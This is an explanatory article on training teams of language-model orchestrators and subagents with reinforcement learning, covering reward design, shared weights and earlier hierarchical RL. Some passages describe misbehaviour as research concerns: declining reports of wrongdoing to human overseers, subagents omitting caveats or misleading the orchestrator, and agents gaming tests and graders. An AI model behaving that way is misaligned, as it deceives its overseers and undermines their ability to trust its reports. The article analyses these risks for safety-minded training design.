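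Jha and colleagues point out that Zarov and colleagues didn't train a single-agent model on the same tasks, so the experiments don't show how the same training would have affected an agent that always works alone. They add that a gain could come from one specialist reading everyone else's text and in effect seeing everything. The baselines also don't include a team with frozen specialists, so the experiments show that co-training on one collective reward can work, but not that it works better than freezing the specialists.

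Training every role at once succeeded in Avalon-M1 but collapsed in *MetaAgent-X*. One plausible reason is that Avalon-M1 used more data per update. It used 200 to 900 groups of 16 rollouts, or 3,200 to 14,400 rollouts, while *MetaAgent-X* used 8 problems with 16 runs each, or 128. If the problem is noise from other instances' choices, even 3,200 rollouts, 25 times as many as in *MetaAgent-X*, would cut it to a fifth. But the systems also differ in model size, tasks and how they compute advantages, and nobody has varied the batch size alone.

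### Whose consequences each role learns to weigh

A frozen subagent receives no gradient from the final result, so training can't reinforce a helpful omission like the one in the Forbes example. Avalon-M1's collective reward can reinforce such an omission, but M-GRPO does so more weakly, because only 0.4 of the subagent's reward depends on the final answer and the judge may mark the report down for the omission.

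The final reward can still influence a frozen subagent through its checkpoint. PARL's subagents come from intermediate checkpoints, and the Kimi Team replaced small subagents with larger ones as training went on. If a replacement has already learned from final results, it keeps the resulting habits. Something similar probably happened in the M-GRPO comparison, where Hong and colleagues froze the subagent only after an earlier stage of reinforcement learning had taught the agents to format their answers. A developer might also use the trained orchestrator's weights in both roles after training, making every subagent a copy of a model that learned from the final reward. So one needs to know how a frozen subagent's checkpoint was made to judge what it has been trained to prioritize.

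An orchestrator can also learn to give whatever instructions raise the score. If subagent reports without caveats lead to better results, training may teach the orchestrator to write "give one figure and no caveats". The subagent then leaves out its caveats even though its weights haven't changed. This influence is easier to detect than a habit of omission in the subagent's weights, because the instruction appears in the record of the rollout.

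Avalon-M1 provides some evidence of what instances neglect under a collective reward. Zarov and colleagues tested whether the model would take part in wrongdoing and whether it would report wrongdoing to human overseers. It refused harmful actions almost every time throughout training, but its reports to humans declined in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the whistleblowing scenario, they fell midway through training and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. A model trained alone, or with frozen specialists, might have changed in the same way.

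### When to freeze and when to co-train

Freezing the subagents makes the most sense when they already do their subtasks well and the team fails because of poor planning. It is the only practical choice when the subagents run on someone else's closed model. It also leaves the developer with only one set of changing weights to monitor, and lets them save compute by using small subagents early in training. For safety, freezing removes the subagents' direct incentive to steer the orchestrator, provided that their checkpoint hadn't already learned to do so.

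The case for co-training is strongest when subagents lack the skills for their subtasks, since better instructions can't supply those skills. The comparison by Hong and colleagues favours co-training, but the collapse in *MetaAgent-X* suggests that simply updating every role at once is risky. A developer with a small budget would do better to train the roles in turn, or to give subagents a reward that reflects their own work. Very large batches may make a single shared reward workable.

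Developers can test whether the subagents are limiting the team's performance before choosing which roles to train. On a sample of tasks, they can replace the subagents with a stronger model while keeping the orchestrator and its instructions the same. If the final score rises sharply, the subagents are limiting performance. If it hardly changes, there is little to gain from training them, and the orchestrator is the better role to train first.

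## Choosing one network for both roles or separate weights

Training the orchestrator alone leaves the subagents unchanged only if the two roles have separate weights. When both run on one network, they differ only in the text in their contexts, which includes a prompt describing the role and its tools. An update based on the orchestrator's tokens then also changes the subagents' weights.

The alternative is to give each role its own weights, either in a complete second network or in an adapter. The most common kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a base model's weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices to them. With one adapter per role, the roles share the base model, but each adapter learns only from its own role's tokens.

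### How an update reaches the other role

Write $g_{\text{orch}}$ for the part of an update that comes from the orchestrator's tokens and $g_{\text{sub}}$ for the part that comes from the subagents' tokens. If the roles share weights, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of a text $y$ in a subagent's context $c_{\text{sub}}$ by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c_{\text{sub}}) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c_{\text{sub}}) \cdot (g_{\text{orch}} + g_{\text{sub}})$$

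The dot product is positive when the update direction makes $y$ more likely and negative when it makes $y$ less likely. With separate weights, the formula no longer contains $g_{\text{orch}}$.

Neither masking nor a separate reward for subagents removes it. A mask determines which tokens contribute to the update, but the changed weights affect everything the network writes, in either role. A separate subagent reward changes only $g_{\text{sub}}$.

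When one network plays both roles, what it learns in one can help or hurt its performance in the other. A network that learns to compare dates carefully as an orchestrator may also become a more careful subagent, but one that learns to give very short final answers may start to write subagent reports that are too short to be useful.

### MATPO: both roles in one model

Mo and colleagues train one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-base, in both roles, using a method they call MATPO. The orchestrator's prompt lists one tool, which starts a subagent, and the subagent's prompt lists tools for searching the web and reading pages.

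For each question, the training program starts several rollouts. Whenever the orchestrator calls its tool, the program starts a nested run of the same model with the subagent's prompt. When the subagent finishes searching, the program prompts it for a summary and passes that to the orchestrator. Mo and colleagues found that the system did worse without this summary step, partly because a subagent's output could end in an unfinished search instead of an answer.

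Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the final answer is correct. The program computes a GRPO advantage for each orchestrator trajectory and copies it to that orchestrator's subagent trajectories. No one scores the subagents' reports, since there are no stored answers to the subtasks. All the trajectories then go into one batch, which updates the one model. Each subagent's report appears in this batch twice. The model trains on it in the subagent's trajectory, but the program masks it in the orchestrator's trajectory, like any other tool response.

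The single-agent baseline used the same base model and training questions:

| Benchmark | Single agent | MATPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text (general assistance) | 32.16% | 42.60% |
| WebWalkerQA (navigating websites) | 30.14% | 33.00% |
| FRAMES (questions that need several sources) | 56.22% | 63.64% |

The largest gain, on GAIA-text, is about 11 questions out of only 103. On GAIA-text and FRAMES, the single agent got worse after 120 training steps while the team kept improving. Mo and colleagues attribute this to unreliable search results, which a team can make up for by starting another subtask.

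Mo and colleagues used one network for both roles, partly for convenience and partly to see whether it would benefit from experience in both. Their experiment shows that one network can learn both roles, but they did not train separate models for comparison, so it does not show whether one network learns them better than two would. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also uses role prompts to run a planner and its workers on one network.

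When only text separates the roles, the model can confuse them. Mo and colleagues saw the orchestrator notice a problem in a subagent's report, then drop its objection and follow the wrong lead. They suspect it deferred because their system formats reports as user messages, and the model tends to comply with users.

### AT-GRPO: comparing outputs from the same context

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some teams with one shared network and others with a separate network for each role. Each team is a pair of agents with no orchestrator. In the coding team, for example, a coder writes a program and a tester writes a test case, and both revise their work when the program's output doesn't match the test.

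They first had to change how GRPO forms groups, because it can fairly compare outputs only if they respond to the same prompt. In a team, the coder and the tester have different prompts, and from the second turn on, each prompt also contains what happened earlier in that rollout. For example, four complete rollouts produce four second drafts of the code, but each revises a different first draft.

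Suppose two of the first drafts have a small error that the coder fixes 90% of the time, and the other two have serious errors that it fixes only 10% of the time. The average score is 0.5, so before normalization, revisions of the good drafts get an average advantage of +0.4 and revisions of the bad drafts get −0.4, even if the coder revises all of them equally well. Zhao and colleagues argue that such comparisons bias the advantages and make training unstable. Schulman and colleagues' result on baselines suggests that the main harm is noise, because an offset that is the same for every revision of a given draft cancels on average. M-GRPO has a similar mismatch because it compares all the subagent calls for a question.

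Comparing only outputs with identical prompts would leave each second draft in a group of one. AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO) avoids this by branching at every turn. The active agent writes four candidate outputs from the same context, and the training program scores them and computes their advantages within that group. The rollout then continues from the highest-scoring candidate. With two agents and four turns, this produces up to 32 outputs per problem, the same number as four complete rollouts.

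Each agent's score is the sum of a team reward and a reward for its own part. In the coding team, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The tester's own reward depends on whether a known correct program passes its test.

AT-GRPO's branching worked much better than plain GRPO on some tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO reached 30% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and AT-GRPO with one network reached 96%. On CodeContests, plain GRPO lowered the team's score from 17.6% to 10.3%, while AT-GRPO raised it slightly to 18.1%. But plain GRPO scored three points higher on Plan-Path, a task of finding a route through a grid.

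The method also shortens the horizon, because a candidate's advantage depends on its score in that turn and not on what happens later. Zhao and colleagues justify this by assuming that an output with a higher immediate score is never worse for the final result. That is plausible for a program that passes more tests, but less so for a report, which may look complete and still mislead the reader. The method would be even harder to apply to an orchestrator's plan, since nobody can score the plan until the subagents finish.

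### Where shared and separate weights did better

Zhao and colleagues tested both arrangements with models of two sizes:

| Benchmark | 1.7B, one network | 1.7B, one per role | 8B, one network | 8B, one per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Sokoban | 10.0% | 11.5% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Plan-Path | 96.0% | 97.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.9% | 24.0% | 30.3% | 33.1% |
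| APPS (code) | 17.6% | 18.6% | 45.8% | 46.5% |
| CodeContests (code) | 4.8% | 7.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.0% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7% | 18.3% | 35.2% | 40.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6% | 35.2% | 56.8% | 56.6% |

Separate networks scored higher than one shared network in 12 of the 18 comparisons and lower in 4. With the small model, they scored an average of 2.4 points higher on the three coding benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the difference between writing code and writing tests. They say the roles overlap more in mathematics, so each can learn from the other's data. That fits the small model's result on OlympiadBench, but with the larger model, separate networks did better on both editions of AIME. Each AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, so a gap of seven points is about two problems.

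Zhao and colleagues also swapped the two separately trained small models on Plan-Path, so that each played the other's role. Success fell from 96% to 6%, below the 10% the pair scored before training. Here, a role prompt was not enough to make a model good at a role it hadn't been trained for. Since either model alone could have caused the drop, the test doesn't show how much each had learned about the other's role.

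Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, included a team with an orchestrator. It writes a plan, three workers each propose a solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer. All of them receive the final reward. One version used a single LoRA adapter for every role, and another used one adapter per type of role, with the three workers sharing theirs. The last column of the table below shows what happened when Zeng and colleagues trained an adapter on a single agent and then put it in every role, without any training as a team:

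| Task and model size | One adapter | One per role | Single-agent adapter in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6B | 31.6% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Mathematics, 1.7B | 52.3% | 55.5% | 58.5% |
| Mathematics, 4B | 69.6% | 67.9% | 76.1% |
| Code, 0.6B | 14.6% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| Code, 1.7B | 19.0% | 21.8% | 21.7% |
| Code, 4B | 31.3% | 33.6% | 40.0% |

One adapter per role was better in five of the six cases. But the single-agent adapter matched or beat both trained teams in most cases, although its training required only one output per attempt instead of five. Skills carried over between roles here, unlike in the Plan-Path swap, probably because the workers all try to solve the whole problem, as the single agent does, whereas the two Plan-Path roles do different jobs. Each score is a run's best result on the same problems used to choose it, and Zeng and colleagues ran each version once,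 so they treat gaps below about two points as ties.

### Interference, or just the wrong weighting

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares a shared adapter with separate adapters for a searcher and an answer writer. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, perhaps because each role benefited from the other's data, but the separate adapters did better in the end. The paper attributes this to less interference, where an update that improves one role makes the other worse.

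Zeng and colleagues saw nearly the opposite pattern in mathematics, where separate adapters usually learned faster but often lost their lead later. They attributed the shared adapter's slow start to the training program, which averages over the tokens in each output before averaging over outputs. A one-line final answer therefore counts as much as a solution thousands of tokens long. The token gradients in a long output also partly cancel when averaged, which probably increases the short output's influence further. The role that gives the final answer had far more than its proportional share of the update, so the roles that solve the problem learned slowly.

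Zeng and colleagues gave longer outputs more weight in a team of three solvers and one role that combines their answers. The shared adapter then needed 136 steps instead of 281 to reach 90% of the gain, and its best score about matched that of separate adapters. So the weighting of the roles, rather than a conflict between their goals, explains much of the deficit in this case. MATPO avoids this imbalance because it divides by the total number of tokens in the rollout.

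With separate adapters, the mathematics score of the orchestrator team using the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 67.9% at step 100 to 60.0% at step 180. The workers' adapter received three times as much data as the orchestrator's, and the program used it to make three successive weight updates per training step instead of one. In the solver team, combining the three updates into one did not slow learning, and the score did not decline even in a longer run. A developer who separates the roles should therefore check how often each adapter is updated and stop training before the score drops.

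### What separate weights cost

A complete second network needs its own memory for weights and for the optimizer, the part of the training program that computes each weight change. It also needs its own processors or must take turns on shared ones. Zhao and colleagues gave each model a separate pool of processors. Mo and colleagues count one text-generating server per model and note that the work is uneven, since an orchestrator has little to do while it waits for reports. With one network, the same processors can serve whichever role is busy.

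Adapters need much less memory than separate full sets of weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank 64, the rank Zeng and colleagues used, has about 524,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The base model and the text-generating server took up most of the memory in their experiments, so a few extra adapters made little difference. The server only has to apply the right adapter to each request.

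Using separate weights also gives each model less training data. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a training framework that supports both arrangements, trains each model only on data from the roles it plays. If an orchestrator calls three subagents in every rollout, a shared network trains on four trajectories per rollout, while a separate orchestrator trains on one. The framework also allows partial sharing, in which similar roles use one model and the others have their own. In a team with several kinds of search subagent, the searchers could then train on each other's data while the orchestrator keeps separate weights.

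One network makes sense when the roles need similar skills or training data is scarce. When the roles need different skills and the subagents already provide plenty of data, one adapter per role seems the better default, because it gives most of the separation between roles for little extra memory. None of these experiments compared adapters with fully separate networks on the same team.

### A short reward on shared weights

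Suppose a developer gives subagents only a subtask reward, to keep their horizon short, while the orchestrator learns from the final answer. With separate weights, the subagent's updates reflect consequences only up to its report. With one network, $g_{\text{orch}}$ also changes the weights the subagent runs on, and $g_{\text{orch}}$ reflects consequences up to the checker's verdict. It follows from the update formula that the subtask reward limits the horizon for the subagent's own tokens, but not for all the training that affects its behaviour. Avalon-M1 also shares weights, but it doesn't have this mismatch because every instance learns from the collective reward.

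A subtask reward can correct spillover only in behaviour that it scores. Suppose the orchestrator in the Forbes example learns to leave doubts out of its final answers because the checker checks only for the right name. The subagents share its weights, so they may start leaving doubts out of their reports too. If the subtask grader deducts points for omitting a doubt, the subagent's own training discourages this. If the grader checks only the birth year, omitting the doubt doesn't change the score, so on average the subtask reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

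The formula doesn't show how large this effect is, or whether the subagent learns anything about later consequences. A subagent that leaves out doubts may have picked up a writing habit, or it may have learned to choose its words for their effect on the final answer. The second would be a longer horizon in the sense that matters for safety. The studies by Zhao, Zeng and their colleagues measured accuracy, which can't distinguish these cases.

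A developer could measure the size of the spillover fairly easily by applying only the orchestrator's part of an update and checking how much the probabilities of a fixed set of subagent reports change. Testing for a longer horizon would take more work. The developer could train a shared and a separate version with the same rewards, then give the subagents some tasks where an accurate report would lower the team's final score and others where it would not. If the shared version distorted its reports more often than the separate one, and only in the first kind of task, that would be evidence that the orchestrator's horizon had carried over to the subagents. Distortion at the same rate in both kinds of task would suggest a habit instead.

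## What earlier manager and worker systems rewarded

Researchers rewarded workers for their own subtasks long before anyone trained teams of language models. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a manager sets subgoals and workers pursue them. Its developers mostly wanted faster learning, not safety, but they also had to decide how far into the future a worker's reward should extend. Their results show the drawbacks of a short horizon and when a manager can make up for them.

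### Feudal learning and reward hiding

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton modelled a learning system on a feudal estate. An agent had to find a hidden goal in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They repeatedly split the maze into quarters and gave every area at every level its own manager. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current area. The order became part of what the lower manager observed, and the lowest level moved the agent.

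Under their rule of *reward hiding*, a manager rewards a subordinate for carrying out an order, whether or not the order helps. A subordinate told to go south is rewarded for going south even if the goal lies to the north, and it gets nothing if it disobeys and happens to reach the goal. Low-level managers can therefore become competent before the system has ever reached the goal. The subtask reward in the four-rollout example works the same way, since it reinforces A's correct reports even when the team fails.

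*Information hiding* keeps each level's learning problem small by limiting what that level sees. A subordinate doesn't know what order its manager received from above, and a manager doesn't see its subordinates' choices. The manager needs to know only whether they fulfilled its order and at what cost.

The feudal system learned more slowly at first than an ordinary learner without a hierarchy, because it wasted many moves on orders that were impossible or inappropriate. Later it learned much faster, because a high-level manager could send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze. The same pattern appeared when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either learner, so the comparison is rough.

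The system also took some unnecessarily long routes. Subordinates had to learn to carry out every order they might receive, including useless ones. Dayan and Hinton concede that a subordinate could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the higher-level task. But if every subordinate knew everything, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze.

### MAXQ and the two-door problem

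Dietterich's 2000 paper *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes precisely what such a system loses. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks. Each subtask has a condition for ending, a list of permitted actions (which can include other subtasks), and a *pseudo-reward* for each possible end state, based on how desirable that state is.

The value of calling subtask $a$ from a parent task $i$ in state $s$ then splits into two parts:

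$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

The value $V(a,s)$ is the expected reward while the subtask runs, and the completion function $C(i,s,a)$ is the expected reward for finishing the parent task afterwards. In Dietterich's example, a taxi loses 1 point per action and earns 20 for delivering a passenger. Fetching the passenger takes two actions, so $V$ is −2. Delivery takes eight more, so $C$ is 20 − 8 = 12, and the total is 10. The worker that fetches the passenger learns from $V$ and its pseudo-reward, so it learns about later consequences only if the programmer builds them into the pseudo-reward.

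Dietterich calls a policy *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of all the policies that the hierarchy permits. He calls it *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. MAXQ guarantees only recursive optimality.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a manager orders a worker to leave a room with two doors, and there is a 1-point penalty for each step.

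| | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door one | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Door two | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A worker rewarded for leaving the room quickly takes door one, because it scores −3 there and −5 at door two, but the whole trip then takes 13 steps. This choice is recursively optimal, because the worker has done its own subtask as well as possible. If the worker is rewarded for the whole trip, it takes door two, which scores −9 instead of −13 and is hierarchically optimal. More training won't help the first worker, since it already maximizes its reward.

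The programmer can correct the choice by adding a pseudo-reward for each door. If each pseudo-reward equals the value of the rest of the trip, −10 for door one and −4 for door two, the worker chooses correctly from anywhere in the room. A rougher estimate can fail. A bonus of 3 points for door two is enough in the example, but not from a square 1 step from door one and 6 steps from door two. Door two is still better from there, with a total of 10 steps against 11, but the worker compares −1 with −3 (−6 + 3) and takes door one.

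Dietterich also describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses for these values, solves the problem, updates the guesses from the solution and repeats. It finds the best plan the hierarchy allows, but solving the problem repeatedly can take as long as solving it undivided. A simpler remedy is to define two subtasks, "leave by door one" and "leave by door two", and let the manager learn which to call. The worker's horizon stays short and the trip still takes 9 steps.

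Dietterich accepted the weaker standard because it makes subtasks reusable. If the goal moves so that door one is now 4 steps from it and door two is 10, a worker rewarded for the whole trip has to know where the goal is and learn a different answer for each location, whereas a worker rewarded only for leaving can ignore the goal. In one of his navigation experiments, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as a learner with no hierarchy when its subtasks ignored irrelevant information, and much more slowly when they didn't. The learner with no hierarchy ended up with routes only about one step shorter on average, so the loss from recursive optimality was small, but Dietterich warns that it can be large in other problems.

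A designer can choose between the two standards separately for each subtask. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that MAXQ allows this by passing relevant facts, such as the destination, to a subtask as parameters. But a worker that knows where the goal is will still take door one if it is rewarded only for leaving quickly.

Subtask rewards also have to be defined carefully. In another maze, Dietterich found that a worker rewarded for leaving a corridor would tend to step back into the junction it had just come from, because that was the easiest way out. He had to require it to reach a different junction.

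### FeUdal Networks: a worker with two rewards

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the feudal idea to neural networks that play video games. Their Manager doesn't give orders such as "go north". It outputs a direction in an internal representation of the game that it learns for itself, and the direction describes how the state should change over the next ten steps. The Worker chooses the individual moves. Its intrinsic reward, meaning a reward that the system generates itself, measures how well recent changes match the Manager's directions:

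$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state in the learned representation, $g_{t-i}$ is the direction the Manager set $i$ steps ago, and $c$ is 10. The cosine is 1 if the state moved exactly in the Manager's direction and −1 if it moved the opposite way.

Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the Worker on the game's reward as well as an intrinsic reward, rather than hiding the game's reward from it completely. The Worker maximizes $R_t + \alpha R^I_t$, where $R_t$ is the return from the game, $R^I_t$ is the intrinsic return, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the Manager's directions. The Manager learns from the game's reward alone.

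The two modules can also have different discount factors. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, the Manager's was 0.999 and the Worker's was 0.99. A reward 500 steps away therefore counts for about 61% of its value for the Manager and less than 1% for the Worker, so the Worker has a short horizon even though it receives the final score.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system got through the first room in fewer than 200 million training steps, while a network without the hierarchy needed more than 300 million. On *Seaquest* and *Breakout*, however, the ordinary network with a short horizon performed best.

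Vezhnevets and colleagues also tested a purely feudal Worker, trained on the intrinsic reward alone. It beat the other simplified versions, including one with no intrinsic reward whose Manager learned from gradients passed back through the Worker, but it did worse than the Worker trained on both the intrinsic and task rewards. This is evidence that complete reward hiding can reduce performance. M-GRPO trains its subagents on a similar mixture of rewards.

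### HIRO: a manager whose worker keeps changing

A manager also has to learn what its orders will accomplish, which changes as the worker improves. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with HIRO, a system that controls a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. At regular intervals, the manager sets a goal for how the ant's body and limbs should change position. The worker's reward is the negative distance between the ant's position and that goal, with nothing added for success at the overall task.

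HIRO needs less new data because it learns repeatedly from stored experience, but that experience becomes misleading as the worker changes. For example, if the manager set a goal of 5 metres north and a clumsy early worker moved only 1, the record pairs the 5-metre goal with 1 metre of movement, which is no longer accurate once the worker has improved. HIRO therefore replaces the recorded goal. It considers ten candidates, including the original goal and the movement that occurred, and keeps the one most likely to make the current worker act as the old worker did. In this example, that might be "1 metre north".

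With this correction, HIRO succeeded 99% of the time in a maze, 92% in a task where the ant had to push a block aside, and 66% in one where it had to push a block into a gap and cross it. A learner without a hierarchy made almost no progress. Leaving out the correction did surprisingly little harm in the maze but hurt performance on both block tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that errors still build up even with the correction, because the current worker would not pass through exactly the same states as the old one.

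Nachum, Lee and their colleagues also tried training the worker first and then freezing it. This clearly beat HIRO on a simple apple-gathering task but did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needed new skills as it reached new places. The result supports the earlier advice to freeze subagents only when they can already do their subtasks. As a compromise, *RMTL* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, freezes a trained worker for the manager's first 50,000 steps, then lets it learn again at a lower rate. The paper reports that the initial freeze was important to keep the manager from collapsing onto a few choices.

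### Many workers and one manager

In the systems above, only one worker acts at a time. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) describes a system closer to an orchestrator with parallel subagents. In its main experiment, a speaker that can't move knows which landmark each listener should reach, but the listeners don't know their targets. The speaker acts as manager and receives the task reward. Each listener is rewarded for approaching whichever landmark the speaker names, even if it is the wrong one.

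They compared this arrangement with two methods that give all agents a shared reward. One, MADDPG, also trains with access to every agent's observations. The scores below are for six landmarks, and scores closer to zero are better. An agent that simply goes to the middle of the landmarks scores −18.95.

| Listeners | Feudal rewards | Shared reward, MADDPG | Shared reward, separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|
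| 1 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 |
| 3 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 |
| 5 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
| 10 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

With one listener, feudal rewards had no advantage over MADDPG. With ten listeners, both shared-reward methods did worse than going to the middle. This fits the earlier finding that a shared reward becomes noisier as a team grows.

The rewards weren't the only reason the feudal system did well. Ahilan and Dayan trained the listeners before the speaker and made the speaker repeat each message for several steps, so that listeners had time to act on it. Without this repetition, the feudal system did only about as well as MADDPG in a version with one listener and twelve landmarks. Repeating messages didn't help MADDPG, so the advantage seems to come from combining repetition with the feudal rewards. The experimenters also decided in advance which reward each message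 would produce, and the speaker already had all the information needed to choose the targets.

### What carries over to language models

The two-door problem also applies to subagents. Suppose a subagent can report a figure after 3 searches without naming its source, which leaves the orchestrator 10 steps of checking. It could instead run 5 searches and include the source, which leaves 4 steps. A subagent rewarded for a correct figure and a short search will choose the first option. The orchestrator can prevent this by asking for the source, just as the manager can ask for door two, if the subagent's reward depends on following the whole instruction.

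But an orchestrator can only request information it predicts it will need. A subagent might find that two people share the name it is searching for, which the orchestrator may not have requested. Ahilan and Dayan left open how a manager might give workers an incentive to share information that only the workers have. This question matters more for language model teams because a subagent's whole job is often to find information.

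Written subgoals are more flexible than the older ones but harder to score. Dayan and Hinton's system could check which part of the maze the agent was in, and HIRO could measure the distance to a goal position. When Nachum, Lee and their colleagues replaced HIRO's positions with goals in a learned representation, success fell to zero on all three navigation tasks. No simple formula measures whether a subagent has "investigated the causes of the shortage", so rewarding a language model for a subtask often requires another model as judge.

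Today's workers also start with skills, since a pretrained language model can already follow many instructions. In the maze system, subordinates had to learn basic moves, and reward hiding helped partly because it let them do so while their managers were still giving bad orders. A manager today still has to learn what its particular workers can do. *SCOPE* (2025) trains a manager and an "employee" for text-based environments, and the manager practices in a simulated world that accounts for the employee's limits. If the employee can't reach a proposed subgoal within a set number of steps, the simulated world doesn't change, so the manager gains nothing by proposing it.

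The benefits of hierarchy in older systems may not carry over to language model teams. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, found that most of the benefit in their tasks came from better exploration, and that simpler exploration methods did about as well. Developers, however, use subagents mainly to save context and time. Separate credit for planning and acting can be useful even without separate workers. In *HiPER* (2026), one language model writes both the subgoals and the actions, and the training program computes advantages for each level.

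Pretraining also weakens information hiding. The subordinates in the maze attached no meaning to an order beyond its effect on their choices. A language model asked for two billionaires' birth years can guess that someone wants to compare their ages. Hiding the final reward from this subagent removes its direct incentive to influence the comparison, but it may still understand what the comparison is for.

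The biggest difference is that a subagent can persuade the orchestrator through its report. A worker in the maze couldn't convince its manager that it had gone south when it had gone north, because the system checked its position. An orchestrator often knows what a subagent found only from the report. If the orchestrator also judges whether the subtask succeeded, the subagent is rewarded for satisfying the orchestrator, and a confident report of a wrong birth year may do that better than an honest report of conflicting sources. Reward hiding therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the report alone, such as a stored answer or a grader that opens the cited pages.

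## Giving subagents a reward for their own subtask

To reward a language model subagent for its own subtask, a developer first has to build a way to score that subtask. Few developers rely on that score alone. Zhang classified 51 works by type of reward, most of them on language model teams. Fifteen used a hybrid of several types, ten used a shared reward, and four used a purely individual one. Zhang selected the works by hand, so the counts are only a rough guide to the field.

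### Where the score comes from

The most reliable source of a subtask reward is an automatic check. In the coding team that Zhao and colleagues trained, the tester earned its own reward if a known correct program passed its test. This works when developers know the form of the subtask in advance. But an orchestrator usually invents subtasks during the rollout, so there are no stored answers to check against. It could write a check along with each instruction, such as a test for a function, but it could then inflate the score by writing a test that almost any output passes. The subagent could also inflate the score by writing code that handles only the tested inputs, or by editing the test if it has access to the file.

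A second option is to have the orchestrator grade the report, since its context includes the reason the report was needed. However, the final reward doesn't train the orchestrator to grade accurately, because its grades don't affect its answer. If the orchestrator is also rewarded for successful subtasks, it can increase its own reward by grading generously. If it grades a report after using it, the grade may reflect the report's effect on the final answer, which extends the subagent's horizon beyond its own subtask.

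A separate judge model avoids the timing problem if the developer shows it only the instruction, the report and a log of the subagent's work. The subagent can still learn to write whatever the judge tends to score highly, such as long lists of citations. The orchestrator can also raise the grade by writing a vague instruction that is easy to satisfy.

The easiest score to compute is one for completion, such as PARL's temporary bonus for finished subtasks. A subagent can earn it even if its report is worthless, and an orchestrator can earn more of it by assigning trivial subtasks.

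### When a better local score hurts the team

Even a score that nobody distorts can teach the wrong behaviour. Wolpert and Tumer studied this problem in *collectives*, systems in which each agent maximizes a private utility while the designer cares about a single world utility. They call a system *factored* if the private utilities are consistent with the world utility. As *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains, a change by one agent that raises its private utility then can't lower the world utility. For subagent $i$, this means

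$$g_i(a_i', \pi_{-i}) > g_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; G(a_i', \pi_{-i}) \ge G(a_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Here $g_i$ is the subagent's average local score, $G$ is the team's average final score, and $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are two reports the subagent could write. The policies of all the other instances, $\pi_{-i}$, stay fixed, but the text they write can change. For example, the orchestrator reads the new report and reacts to it, and $G$ includes the effects of that reaction.

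Suppose an orchestrator has room for 20,000 tokens of reports from five subagents, and each normally writes 3,000. A judge gives points for every relevant fact in a report. One subagent expands its report to 9,000 tokens, and its grade rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The reports now total 21,000 tokens, so the system cuts off the end of the last one, losing a fact the answer needed, and the final score falls from 1 to 0. This reward violates the condition because it raised the subagent's grade for a change that lowered the team's score.

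With only two subagents, the same long report would have been harmless. The subagent can't tell which case it is in because it doesn't see the other reports. A limit of 4,000 tokens per report would prevent the overflow. A length penalty could also work, but it would have to exceed 0.033 points per thousand tokens to outweigh the gain of 0.2, and it would then discourage thorough reports in small teams too.

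A useless reward can easily satisfy the condition. If every completed report earns 1, no change to a completed report can raise the local score, so the condition holds, but the subagent learns nothing about quality. A useful local score should also rank the subagent's options in the same order as the final score does. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* describes alignment between private and world utilities in terms of such rankings.

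A shared reward always meets the condition, because the two scores are identical, but the other agents add noise to it. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls a private utility more *learnable* the more it depends only on the agent's own move. In general, a collective can't meet the condition and also give every agent a utility that depends only on its own move. A pure subtask reward is as learnable as possible, so we should expect it to violate the condition in some teams.

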